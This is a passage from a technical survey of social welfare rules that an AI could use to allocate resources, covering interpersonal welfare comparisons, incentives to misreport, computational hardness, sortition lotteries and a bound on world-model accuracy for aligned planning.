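The zeros must also stay fixed, and it is not enough for everyone to share one. Suppose the AI could move the shared zero and change each person's unit separately. It could multiply Ana's numbers by 10, add 10 to everyone's, and then divide Ana's by 10. Her numbers would go up by 1 and everyone else's by 10, so the zeros would no longer match. D'Aspremont and Gevers use an argument of this kind to show that a shared but movable zero, without a common unit, is no better than having no comparisons at all.

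### What a threshold adds

To apply a headcount rule, we need to know only whether each person has enough in each outcome. Nebel combines such a rule with a leximin tie-break, and the combined rule satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability while using only level comparisons. With the threshold at 5, it ranks (1, 9) above (4, 4), because one person has enough in (1, 9) and nobody does in (4, 4).

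The rule is neither leximin nor leximax, so it must violate the invariance condition. Taking the square roots of the levels in (1, 9) and (4, 4) gives (1, 3) and (2, 2). If the threshold stays at 5, nobody has enough in either new outcome, and the rule switches to preferring (2, 2). If we also take the square root of the threshold, which is about 2.24, the ranking stays the same. Nebel takes this to show that the rule needs only ordinal levels plus one special level. Likewise, a rock collector can insist on stones above a certain hardness even if the hardness scale only ranks stones.

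Nebel also describes a rule that gives each person their own welfare threshold, counts how many people are above theirs, and breaks ties by Ana's welfare first, then Ben's, then Cal's. The rule requires no comparisons between people and is not a dictatorship, so it avoids Arrow's conclusion. However, someone has to choose the thresholds, and giving the same importance to lifting Ana over hers as to lifting Cal over his serves much the same purpose as comparing their welfare.

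Shortfall rules need more information. Ana starts 4 points below a threshold of 5, and Ben starts 1 point below it. Adding these shortfalls makes sense only if a point is the same amount of welfare for both people, so the rule requires difference comparisons. Breaking headcount ties by total welfare requires them too. If a shortfall rule takes logarithms first, it needs a fixed zero for each person instead of a common unit, provided that each person's threshold is rescaled along with their welfare.

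### What full cardinal comparability leaves

In *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, Sakamoto (2021) asks which rules remain if the AI can compare people's welfare levels and differences but the welfare scale has no meaningful zero or unit. Any such rule that also satisfies strong Pareto and continuity can give each outcome a score with three properties. If everyone has the same welfare, the score equals that welfare. If everyone's welfare changes from w to a + bw, the score changes in the same way. Wherever the score varies smoothly, it is a weighted sum of people's welfare, with weights that can depend on the distribution.

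Sakamoto calls this a weighted utilitarianism with variable weights, but it is less close to utilitarianism than the name suggests. The result allows rules that favour equality, such as average welfare minus a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, or the rank weights of 5, 3 and 1 discussed under leximin. The second property excludes the prioritarian rules. Under the square-root rule, for example, (1, 9) is as good as everyone being at 4. If everyone gains 7, the property requires the new distribution to be as good as everyone being at 11, but the rule makes it as good as everyone being at about 11.66.

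Adding separability gives each person a fixed weight, and anonymity makes the weights equal, so only the utilitarian rule is left. If the rule need not be continuous, leximin is possible again. Sakamoto recounts a 1978 result by Deschamps and Gevers that separability, anonymity, strong Pareto and minimal equity leave only leximin and utilitarianism. So a developer who has only full cardinal information and wants a continuous rule that favours equality has to give up separability.

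Sakamoto considers the invariance condition itself too strong. If it applied to incomes, the ranking of ($1, $5, $10) and ($2, $3, $5) would have to match the ranking of ($11 million, $15 million, $20 million) and ($12 million, $13 million, $15 million), even though people are extremely poor in the first pair and all rich in the second.

### Do these conditions really exclude priority?

In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) argue that the standard framework does not distinguish real changes in welfare from changes of scale. Suppose that welfare is life expectancy, and that a rule maximizes the total if everyone reaches 25 years and otherwise maximizes the minimum. It ranks (40, 70) above (50, 50). If all lives become half as long, the outcomes are (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the rule ranks (25, 25) higher. Measured in half-years, these shorter lives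 are (40, 70) and (50, 50), and (50, 50) should still rank higher because the 25-year threshold is now 50 half-years. But a procedure that receives only the numbers cannot distinguish this case from the original one, so it must give the same ranking in both cases.

One solution is to give the procedure the scale along with the numbers. Independence and Pareto then apply only to comparisons on the same scale. A developer can choose any ranking that meets the other axioms on one scale, and the invariance condition then determines the equivalent ranking on every other scale. If the unit changes from years to half-years, the threshold changes from 25 to 50 and the ranking of actual lives stays the same. With this approach, even Arrow's conclusion no longer follows.

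Nebel objects that this requires a different function for each scale, and proposes treating welfare as a quantity with a unit, like 5 kilograms, instead of a bare number. In the Kolm–Pollak formula, κ then becomes an amount per unit of welfare. If the unit doubles in size, the welfare numbers halve, the number for κ doubles, and the ranking stays the same. Similarly, a tree that doubles in height every year grows at the same rate whether we measure time in years or months. A rule can therefore depend on the absolute size of a welfare gap without assuming a natural unit of welfare. Such a rule can also give priority to the worse off when some welfare levels are negative.

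This seems right as a matter of logic. Doubling everyone's welfare is a real change, and there is no obvious reason it should never alter a ranking. The remaining case for invariance is about knowledge. If everyone were twice as well off in every option, people might not be able to tell by comparing lives with one another, yet the correct Kolm–Pollak ranking could be different. Nebel replies that some rankings may be unknowable, that Pareto and separability would still settle others, and that moral judgments about outcomes can themselves be evidence of how well off people are. Nebel concedes that a theory without special levels or gaps is simpler, but does not consider simplicity decisive.

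An AI has to compute the ranking, however, so κ needs a definite value. The developer would have to specify, by pointing to actual lives, how large a gap in welfare doubles the weight of a benefit. An Atkinson rule with γ above 0 would require the same kind of decision about which life counts as zero.

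## Where comparable welfare numbers could come from

Choosing κ by pointing to actual lives assumes that people can compare one life with another. For much of the twentieth century, many economists thought that no evidence could support such comparisons. Robbins (1997), an influential sceptic, described a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin but thought that nobody could prove him wrong. On this view, nobody could establish that Cal gains four times as much from a unit as Ana does. Robbins still thought the dispute mattered little in practice, since people can decide to treat everyone as equally capable of happiness, as long as they admit that the decision is ethical.

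Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that everyone makes these comparisons. Someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert will ask which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi writes a person's utility as V(A, R), where A is what the person has and R lists the inborn traits, education and experiences that explain why people respond differently to the same things. Because R contains all the differences between people, V is the same for everyone. Nobody knows V well, so estimates will sometimes be badly wrong, especially about people from a very different culture, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether the admirers of an esoteric art form really enjoy it, but thinks that few important decisions depend on them.

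This is a good answer to the worry that other minds are hidden, but a weaker one to the Brahmin. Even if psychologists could predict everything Ana and Cal would choose and say, someone would still have to decide when two people count as equally satisfied. Peter Hammond, whose equity axiom underlies leximin, accepted that such comparisons express ethical values but saw this as no reason to give them up. An official who funds one patient's treatment instead of another's has already compared the two patients, and might as well do so openly.

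Refusing to compare people's welfare is not neutral either. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) imagines five kindergarten children and two options, x and y. Four prefer x, which lets them choose 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness and prefers y, which would cure her. Under x, she would die a long, terrifying death. The rankings favour x by four to one, but almost nobody who knew the facts would choose it.

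### Would you rather be Ana or Ben?

One way to compare people's welfare is to ask respondents whether they would rather be Ana in outcome x, with her illness and tastes, or Ben in outcome y. Economists call the answers extended preferences. A ranking of all such positions gives level comparisons, which are enough for leximin.

A judge's preferences between gambles can show how welfare differences compare across people. Suppose a judge prefers an even chance of being Ana at her best or Ben at his worst to an even chance of being Ana at her worst or Ben at his best. The judge is treating the gap between Ana's best and worst as larger than the gap between Ben's. The utilitarian rule needs this kind of comparison. Harsanyi describes the same test for gaps within one person's life. If the judge can also identify a life that is only just worth living, the Atkinson rules can use its welfare level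 as their zero.

The main difficulty is deciding whose answers to use. A judge who admires achievement might rather be a frustrated inventor than a contented clerk, while another might prefer to be the clerk, even though both judges know how satisfied each person is. The developer has to pick a judge or average several, and either choice affects who counts as badly off. Answers about gambles also reflect how much the judge dislikes risk. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance.

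*Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, defends a more direct approach. People can be more or less satisfied, so satisfaction has a size, and Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the common unit. This would make gains comparable without a judge. But it assumes that this smallest increase is worth the same to everyone, so under the utilitarian rule a person who notices smaller increases would have a stronger claim to the resource.

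### Rescaling everyone's preferences

A developer who wants to avoid judging lives can give everyone the same scale. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's values so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds up the rescaled values for each option. Suppose P values option x at 10 and option y at 0, while Q values x at 0 and y at 6. After rescaling, x is worth 1 to P and 0 to Q, and y is worth 0 to P and 1 to Q. Both options total 1, so they tie.

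Now add an option w that is worth 0 to P and −6 to Q. P's rescaled numbers for x and y stay the same, but Q's range now runs from −6 to 6, so x rises to 0.5 for Q while y stays at 1. Option x therefore wins by 1.5 to 1, although P and Q value x and y exactly as they did before. This violates independence, because the ranking of x and y now depends on w.

Pearce argues that when information is scarce, a rational observer should violate independence, because people's views of other options are evidence of how much they care. If Q regards w as far worse than x, for example, that could be evidence that Q has only a modest stake in the choice between x and y. But it is evidence only if w arose in the ordinary course of events, not if a supporter of x invented it.

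With only two options, range rescaling gives each person 1 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other, so it becomes majority voting. It would choose the extra toys in Pearce's example, and it can produce the same cycle as the ABC, BCA and CAB voters in Arrow's problem. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that every method of this kind produces cycles if it rescales separately for each decision. The paper proposes rescaling once, over all the options that could ever arise. That also lets a decision matter more to one person than to another, but the AI would need to know where each option falls in a person's whole range of possible lives.

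Range rescaling discards nearly all the information in the original table for Ana, Ben and Cal. Depending on how the AI divides the ten units, Ana's welfare ranges from 1 to 6, Ben's from 4 to 14 and Cal's from 8 to 28. Each person's rescaled number is therefore the fraction of the units they receive. These fractions always add up to 1, so relative utilitarianism ranks giving everything to Ana equal to giving everything to Cal. A version that maximizes the lowest rescaled number splits the units equally. Neither rule uses Ana's starting level of 1 or her small gain from each unit.

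Amartya Sen thought the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary because one could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make all their numbers add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods* replies that some methods are fairer than others. Under Sen's alternative, someone who values four options at 10, 0, 0 and 0 gets three times the weight of someone who values them at 0, 10, 10 and 10, although the two differ only in that the 10s and 0s are swapped.

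The paper tentatively favors equalizing variance, a measure of how widely a person's numbers are spread. Suppose that of 100 options, P rates half at 0 and half at 1, while Q rates one at 0, one at 1 and the rest close to 0.5. Both have the same range, so range rescaling leaves Q with almost no influence over most decisions. Equalizing variance makes Q's differences count for about seven times as much relative to P's than under range rescaling. The paper's standard is that everyone should have an "equal say", which is a principle about influence. The paper's authors disagree about whether it bears on how the quantities actually compare.

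*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) argues that rescaling still involves comparisons between people. Many theorists conclude that such comparisons are unnecessary, because relative utilitarianism meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence without assuming that welfare is comparable. But relative utilitarianism compares one person's ratios of welfare gaps with another's. For example, Q's gap between w and x is half the gap between w and y, whatever zero and unit Q uses. Calculating the ratios it compares requires each person's best and worst options, so relative utilitarianism has to give up independence. The Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each person ranks below it, compares places in people's rankings instead.

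Baccelli concludes that any acceptable method has to compare people's welfare or some other facts about them. Marc Fleurbaey and Hammond had dismissed a similar claim as not very profound, because even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli's conclusion is still useful to a developer, because it implies that switching to rescaled preferences replaces one comparison with another that also needs a defence.

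### Income, health and consumption

A person's equivalent income, which is based on their own trade-offs between income and other things, is the income that they would find exactly as good as their actual life if they also had a reference condition such as full health. If Ana earns £30,000 and would find life just as good with £18,000 and full health, her equivalent income is £18,000. Baccelli quotes Fleurbaey and François Maniquet on the general strategy of building indices of well-being from preferences that are not themselves comparable. As long as the reference stays fixed, adding an option like w does not change anyone's equivalent income.

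But the choice of reference can reverse who counts as worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben both earn £30,000 and are in middling health, and Ana cares more about health than Ben does. If the reference is full health, Ana would accept an income as low as £18,000 to be fully healthy and Ben £27,000, so Ana counts as worse off. If the reference is poor health, Ana might need £50,000 to be as well off as she is now and Ben only £35,000, so Ben counts as worse off. Leximin would then help Ben first instead of Ana.

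Equivalent income is an amount of money, so it has a zero and a unit, and all four families can use it. But a developer who thinks money has diminishing returns must first convert equivalent income to welfare.

Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. To value a year with some illness, they may ask people how many healthy years they would accept in place of ten years with the illness. An answer of seven gives each of the ten years a value of 0.7. This resembles range rescaling with fixed ends, so adding options doesn't change the values. The method assumes that a healthy year is equally valuable to everyone, and if the values are averages, a lost finger counts the same for a pianist as for anyone else. All four families of rules can be applied to these values in decisions about health, except that the Atkinson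 rules can't handle the negative values of conditions that people rate as worse than death.

A consumption index applies one formula, such as the logarithm of spending, to everybody, so it misses disadvantages like Ana's. Suppose the AI knows everyone's starting welfare but assumes each person gains 1 point per unit. Under leximin it gives Ana 6.5 units and Ben 3.5, and calculates that both end at 7.5. Ben does, but Ana gains only half a point per unit, so she ends at 4.25.

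### Life-satisfaction surveys and language models

Surveys commonly ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Using the answers as welfare assumes that Ana's 6 and Ben's 6 describe equally good lives. If Ben rates everything two points higher than Ana would, changes in their ratings are still comparable and the utilitarian rule can use them, but leximin might help the wrong person and a headcount might count Ben as having "enough" before he does. If a one-point change also means more for one of them than for the other, the utilitarian rule fails too. More data cannot settle whether someone who has got used to a serious illness and reports an 8 is doing well, because that depends on whether welfare is satisfaction with one's life or something more.

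Researchers have begun to test whether language models could estimate people's answers without asking them. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) used World Values Survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries to compare language models' predictions of life satisfaction with those of conventional statistical models. The language models reproduced familiar patterns, such as the links between life satisfaction and income, education and health, but they predicted less accurately and understated differences between countries. They gave too much weight to factors that sound relevant, such as education and democracy, and too little weight to income and how free people feel in poorer countries. An AI that relied on such estimates could misjudge the well-being of the people who most need its help.

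*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) finds that language models make people's well-being look more alike than it is, while largely preserving its relation to social and economic circumstances. This affects some rules more than others. Suppose a model halves everyone's distance from the average, so that Ana, Ben and Cal appear to start at 2.67, 4.17 and 6.17. Their order is still right, but leximin stops favouring Ana too soon, giving her 7.57 units instead of 8.67, so she ends at 4.79 instead of 5.33. The utilitarian rule is unaffected if the conversion rates are still correct. Even a model that predicted every rating perfectly would depend on the survey's assumption that people use the scale in the same way.

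### Who gains by exaggerating?

Most of these methods rely on what people say about themselves, and people who know how the AI will use their answers may answer differently. The lie that benefits a person most depends on the rule. In each row of the table, one person lies and the others are honest. The headcount row uses 8 units, a threshold of 5 and the total-welfare tie-break.

| Rule | False report | Welfare if honest | Welfare after the lie |
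|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Ana claims a conversion rate of 2.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | Ana claims a conversion rate of 0.25 | 4.53 | 4.93 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | Cal claims a conversion rate of 4 | 9.06 | 10.18 |
| Leximin | Cal claims to start at 1 | 8 | 11.71 |
| Headcount | Ana claims to start at 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule gives more to people who claim they would benefit a great deal, however badly off they claim to be. Leximin gives more to people who seem badly off and hard to help. If Cal also claimed a conversion rate of 0.5, he would get 5 units and end at 18.

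Under the prioritarian rule, anyone who receives a share can gain by claiming to start lower, but whether overstating or understating their conversion rate helps them depends on their starting welfare. With γ = 2, overstating the rate benefits people who start with more than half of their final welfare, as Cal does, and understating it benefits people who start with less than half, as Ana does. Under the headcount rule, Ana can even gain by claiming to be better off than she is. If she reports a starting welfare of 1.5, the AI has just enough units to bring both her and Ben up to the threshold, so she gets 7 units instead of none.

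Rescaling removes the simplest exaggeration, since multiplying all of one's numbers by ten changes nothing, but other exaggerations still work. Once w is added to the options, Q can claim that x is as bad as w, which lowers x to 0 on Q's scale and restores the tie with y. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on the same family of methods, states that any normalization that satisfies Pareto and avoids a dictator is vulnerable to lying.

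Payments can sometimes give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. *The Incentive Costs of Welfare Judgments* (Daske, 2026) studies groups that choose a single quantity, such as how much of a public good to provide. Each person privately knows how much they would gain and how much they care about other people's gains. The planner can charge some people and pay others. These payments may depend on how such traits are distributed, but the policy chosen for a given group must not. A rule has no incentive cost if the payments always cancel out. Otherwise the planner needs outside money or must destroy some of what it collects.

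Daske proves that, for a standard class of payoffs, a smooth rule that responds to people's reports can be costless only if, around each typical case, it maximizes the group's total material gain plus a "relational" term. This term depends on how far people fall short of caring about others as much as themselves. One such term reduces public provision when everyone in the group has limited concern for the others. Maximin, the Nash product, and the sum of utilities that include people's concern for one another generally do not meet this condition. An earlier version of *The Incentive Costs of Welfare Judgments* concluded that only maximizing total material gain was costless, so the relational terms leave planners more choice than that version allowed.

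The theorem gives the utilitarian rule only limited support. It concerns total material gain, which counts a pound equally whoever receives it, and total welfare can be quite different. The theorem also depends on payments. Ana, Ben and Cal make none, and a single false claim won Ana all ten units under the utilitarian rule. A developer who prefers leximin or a prioritarian rule can expect to spend something on subsidies or on checking claims, but probably less if the AI relies on facts that others can verify, such as a medical diagnosis.

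## Finding the best allocation: estimation, algorithms and computational limits

Even with reliable welfare numbers, an AI still has to find the best allocation, which can be far harder than telling which of two allocations is better. Comparing two is easy for all four families. Most of the rules add up one term per person, and leximin sorts a list, which an ordinary computer can do for a million people in about a second. Finding the best allocation can be hard because there are so many candidates. Ten indivisible items can go to three people in 59,049 ways, and a hundred items can go to twenty people in about 10¹³⁰ ways, which is too many to check one at a time.

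### Resources that can be split

Chen and Hooker describe the task as choosing the allocation with the highest social welfare among those that budgets and other limits permit. They point out that developers can use optimization software that researchers have refined for about eighty years. How well the software works depends on the rule. The table gives the optimization problem for each rule when the resource is divisible and each person's welfare wᵢ increases linearly with the amount they receive.

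| Rule | Program | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximize w₁ + … + wₙ | Linear |
| Prioritarian | Maximize g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ) | Convex |
| Maximin | Maximize t, where t ≤ wᵢ for everyone | Linear |
| Sufficientarian, total shortfall | Minimize s₁ + … + sₙ, where sᵢ ≥ θ − wᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 | Linear |
| Sufficientarian, headcount | Maximize z₁ + … + zₙ, where wᵢ ≥ θzᵢ and each zᵢ is 0 or 1 | Mixed-integer |

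Software can solve linear programs with millions of variables. The prioritarian program is also manageable because g is concave, so an allocation that is the best among its neighbours is also the best overall. With several divisible goods and g as the logarithm, the prioritarian program becomes the Eisenberg–Gale program, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *FairDICE* as a classical way to compute fair and efficient market equilibria. The two-step sufficientarian rule requires a second program, which maximizes total welfare while holding the total shortfall at its minimum.

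The headcount program is harder because each person either counts or doesn't. With a single resource, the AI can serve the people who need the fewest units to reach the threshold first, so Ben, who needs 1, comes before Ana, who needs 8. This method fails with many goods. Suppose each person reaches the threshold only by getting the whole of every good on a personal list. The AI must then find the largest group of people whose lists do not overlap. This is the set packing problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

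No single score can represent leximin when welfare is continuous, but solving a sequence of optimization problems can find the best allocation under leximin. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequence devised by Ogryczak and Śliwiński. The first problem maximizes the lowest welfare level. The second maximizes the sum of the two lowest levels without reducing the lowest. Each later problem adds the next-lowest level to the sum and maximizes it without reducing any earlier result, until the sum covers the whole population.

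In the running example, the first program alone determines the allocation, because raising Ana and Ben to 5.33 uses all ten units. But suppose Ana's illness prevents her from using more than 6 units. Her welfare then cannot exceed 4. Ben and Cal start at 4 or above, so any division of the other 4 units between them solves the first program, including the one that yields (4, 4, 16). The second program gives Ben all 4 units, which raises the sum of the two lowest levels from 8 to 12 and yields (4, 8, 8).

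The programs use sums because the second-lowest level is hard to maximize directly. It is 10 in both (0, 10) and (10, 0) but only 5 at their midpoint, (5, 5), so an uphill search could get stuck. The sum of the k lowest levels has no such dips. It equals the largest value, over all levels r, of kr minus everyone's total shortfall below r. For (1, 4, 8) with k = 2, the best r is 4, which gives 8 − 3 = 5. Leximin therefore requires solving one program per person, each about as easy as minimizing a shortfall.

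### Goods that cannot be split

Houses, organs and jobs are indivisible. Suppose people's values are additive, so a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Each person's starting welfare can then be modeled as an extra item that only that person values.

The utilitarian rule remains trivial. Total welfare is the sum of what each item is worth to the person who gets it, so the AI can give each item to whoever values it most. Under the other rules, the right recipient of one item depends on who gets the rest, so assigning items one at a time can miss the best allocation. For example, if two people both value five items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the natural method of giving each item, in that order, to whoever has less so far produces totals of 17 and 13. Giving one person the 8 and the 7 and the other person the rest produces 15 each.

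The utilitarian rule ranks these results equally because both total 30. Maximin, leximin, the Nash product, a headcount with a threshold of 15 and every prioritarian rule rank (15, 15) higher. To apply any of them exactly, the AI has to determine whether the items can be split into two sets of equal value, which is the NP-hard partition problem.

Partition is not a serious obstacle in practice when there are two people and the values are small whole numbers. With more people, *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* (2015) shows that deciding whether everyone can reach a given level is hard even when all the people have identical values and the numbers are small. According to *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026), maximin is NP-hard with only three types of item, such as tents, blankets and stoves, even if everyone ranks them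 in the same order.

This gives the utilitarian rule the practical advantage of simplicity, but a developer would lose that advantage by adding a fairness constraint. *Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2020) shows that maximizing total welfare becomes NP-hard, even for two people, once the allocation must also pass a fairness test.

### How close can an algorithm get?

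An AI that cannot find the best allocation might settle for one that is provably close. For maximin, which computer scientists call the Santa Claus problem, the known guarantees are weak. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that brings the worst-off of n people to within a factor of about √n of the best possible minimum. With 10,000 people, that is one hundredth of the best minimum, up to a constant factor. Another method guarantees a factor of about m^ε for m items, where ε can be any small positive number, but its running time grows rapidly as ε shrinks. It is NP-hard to guarantee more than half of the best minimum. Nobody knows where the best achievable guarantee lies between these limits.

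When people's values are more complicated, with items that can partly substitute for one another, the weak guarantee is nearly the best possible. An algorithm then has to ask people what bundles are worth to them, and Chen and colleagues prove that no polynomial number of questions can guarantee a factor much better than √n. Faster computers would not remove this limit, because it comes from how much the algorithm can learn from the answers.

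Stronger guarantees are possible when each item is worth the same to everyone who can use it and nothing to anyone else. *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (2026) proves that some allocation then gives the worst-off person at least 1/3.4 of the value computed by a certain linear program. The proof doesn't provide a fast way to find that allocation, so an AI could estimate how well off it could make the worst-off person without knowing how to do it.

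The Nash product is easier to approximate. Researchers measure it by the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. For eight years, the best known algorithm guaranteed about 69% of the best possible geometric mean, a factor of e^(1/e) ≈ 1.445. *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) proved that a better factor is possible. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 10⁻⁸⁰ for the improvement, so the result is of theoretical interest. Guaranteeing more than about 93.5% is NP-hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowers that limit to 92.9% under the unique games conjecture, a widely used assumption about which problems are hard.

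The number of people who reach a threshold can be hard to maximize even approximately. Davies, Guruswami and Ren (2025) prove in *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* that, even when it is possible to bring everyone up to the threshold, it is NP-hard to bring nearly everyone nearly up to it, for some fixed meaning of "nearly". The best general method they report, by Golovin, brings a share 1 − 1/k of people to at least 1/k of the threshold. With k = 2, half the people get at least half the threshold, and with k = 10, nine tenths of them get at least a tenth of it, which may be worth very little if anything short of the threshold is useless.

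All these results are about the worst case, so an AI might still do well on the problems it actually faces. Integer-programming software often finds exact solutions to problems that are NP-hard in general.

### Lotteries make leximin easier

If the AI may use a lottery, it can apply leximin to each person's expected welfare, the average over the possible draws. Hartman and colleagues show that this version is no harder than maximizing total welfare. Their method needs only a solver that can maximize total welfare with a weight for each person. It runs the solver repeatedly with different weights and combines the resulting allocations into a lottery.

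Suppose the ten units come as one block that must go to a single person. The possible distributions are (6, 4, 8), (1, 14, 8) and (1, 4, 28). With equal weights, the solver gives the block to Cal. With weights of 2 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0 for Cal, Ana and Ben tie, because a gain of 5 with double weight equals a gain of 10. No set of weights makes the solver split the block, but a lottery can mix the two tied allocations. If Ana wins with probability 0.867 and Ben with probability 0.133, expected welfare is (5.33, 5.33, 8), the same as leximin achieves with divisible units.

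The final outcome will still be either (6, 4, 8) or (1, 14, 8). Leximin applied to final outcomes would give Ana the block for certain, because the lowest level would then be 4 rather than 1. The lottery is easier to compute partly because finding it is a different problem, one about prospects rather than outcomes.

The method also works with approximate solvers. If the solver always finds at least 90% of the best weighted total, the lottery is a 90% approximation of the leximin optimum, as the paper defines it. This is useful when having one item makes another less valuable, as with a second umbrella. In that case, guaranteeing more than about 63% of the leximin optimum is NP-hard, but existing utilitarian algorithms let the method reach 63% with high probability. Hartman and colleagues also apply the method to lotteries for events that groups will attend only together, and to participatory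 budgeting, where residents help decide how a city spends money.

### Leximin in citizens' assemblies

Organizers of citizens' assemblies already use leximin in lotteries of this kind. A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen panel of ordinary people who discuss a public question. Organizers invite thousands of people at random and select the panel from those who volunteer. The volunteers usually include too many graduates, for example, so the panel has to meet quotas for education, age, gender and other features. These quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being selected.

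In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) treat each volunteer's chance of selection as the good to distribute. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, applies leximin to these chances. There are far too many valid panels to list, but a fair lottery never needs more than a few of them. The algorithm therefore starts with a small collection of panels and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats both steps until no panel would help.

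Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an earlier algorithm, LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. The largest pool had 1,727 people for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was 2.6% under LEXIMIN and at most 0.03% under LEGACY. LEXIMIN took 67 minutes on consumer hardware. By June 2021, one British organization had used it to select more than 40 panels. Even deciding whether a valid panel exists is NP-hard, so these results are good evidence that leximin can work in practice despite worst-case hardness.

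Practical use has also revealed weaknesses. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that some volunteers can guarantee themselves a place by lying about their features. Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, so it can give anyone who claims a scarce combination of features a 100% chance. The Nash product has the same problem. Their alternative minimizes the sum of two ratios, the highest chance to the average and the average to the lowest. In most of the real cases they studied, it brought both the highest and lowest chances close to the best achievable values.

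Another problem is that many lotteries can produce the same individual chances of selection. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note that the leximin method uses only a few panels, which can make some volunteers' selections strongly correlated. They propose using the most random lottery that satisfies the quotas and any required individual chances. A rule that ranks lotteries only by individual chances ranks all lotteries with the same chances equally, so a developer who cares about the correlations needs another criterion.

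### Planning for a whole society

In an assembly lottery the algorithm knows exactly what each choice does to everyone's chances. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask what an AI would need if it set taxes and public spending for a society whose reactions it can only predict. They score each state of society by a power mean:

W_q = ((w₁^q + … + wₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

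With q = 1, the power mean is average welfare. It approaches the geometric mean as q approaches 0, and the lowest individual welfare level as q approaches minus infinity. For a fixed population, it ranks distributions the same way as the Atkinson family with γ = 1 − q, so γ = 2 corresponds to q = −1. Values of q above 1 give more weight to the better off. The power-mean family includes maximin but not leximin, Kolm–Pollak or sufficientarian rules.

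Berdoz and Wattenhofer use this score in a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. In their "social" version, the reward for an action is the expected power mean of welfare in the next state, and later rewards are discounted by a factor λ between 0 and 1. They call an AI aligned if it always takes the actions that maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, with high probability, it comes within ε of that maximum.

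The AI predicts the next state with a world model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a probably approximately aligned policy exists if, for every state and action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's is below

ε²(1 − λ)⁴ / 8

The divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and ε is a fraction of the range of possible long-run welfare. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 10%, the divergence can be at most 0.000000125. If an event has a 50% chance, a model that puts it at 50.025% is already at this limit. With λ = 0.99, which gives the future more weight, the model could be wrong by only about 0.00025 percentage points. No economic forecast is nearly this accurate. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a less accurate model might still do well, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

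The planning method in the proof also requires a great deal of computation. It simulates possible next states, asks a sample of people to rate them, and repeats the process from each simulated state. At the same tolerance, even with a perfect world model, it would have to plan at least 64 steps ahead and simulate tens of billions of next states for each action at every step.

### Whom a sample misses

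Asking a whole society to rate each simulated future is impractical, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer calculate how accurately a random sample can estimate the society's welfare. With a population of 1,000,000 and a sample of 10,000, the sample's average under the utilitarian rule has about a 0.06% chance of differing from the true average by more than 2% of the welfare range. For maximin, there is almost no guarantee of accuracy. If one person is much worse off than everybody else, the sample has a 99% chance (1 − 10,000/1,000,000) of missing that person.

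Prioritarian rules fall in between. The next table applies the paper's bound to a million people whose welfare lies between 1 and 10. It gives the sample size that guarantees the same accuracy (an error below 0.18) with the same confidence.

| Rule | q | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 10,000 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 0 | About 64,000 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | −1 | About 800,000 |
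| Maximin | −∞ | Nearly everyone |

These are worst-case figures, and a smaller sample will often do. The pattern is still a drawback of priority, because the more a rule depends on a few badly off people, the more it matters whether the sample includes them. The calculation also assumes a perfectly random sample, but badly off people may be harder to reach than others.

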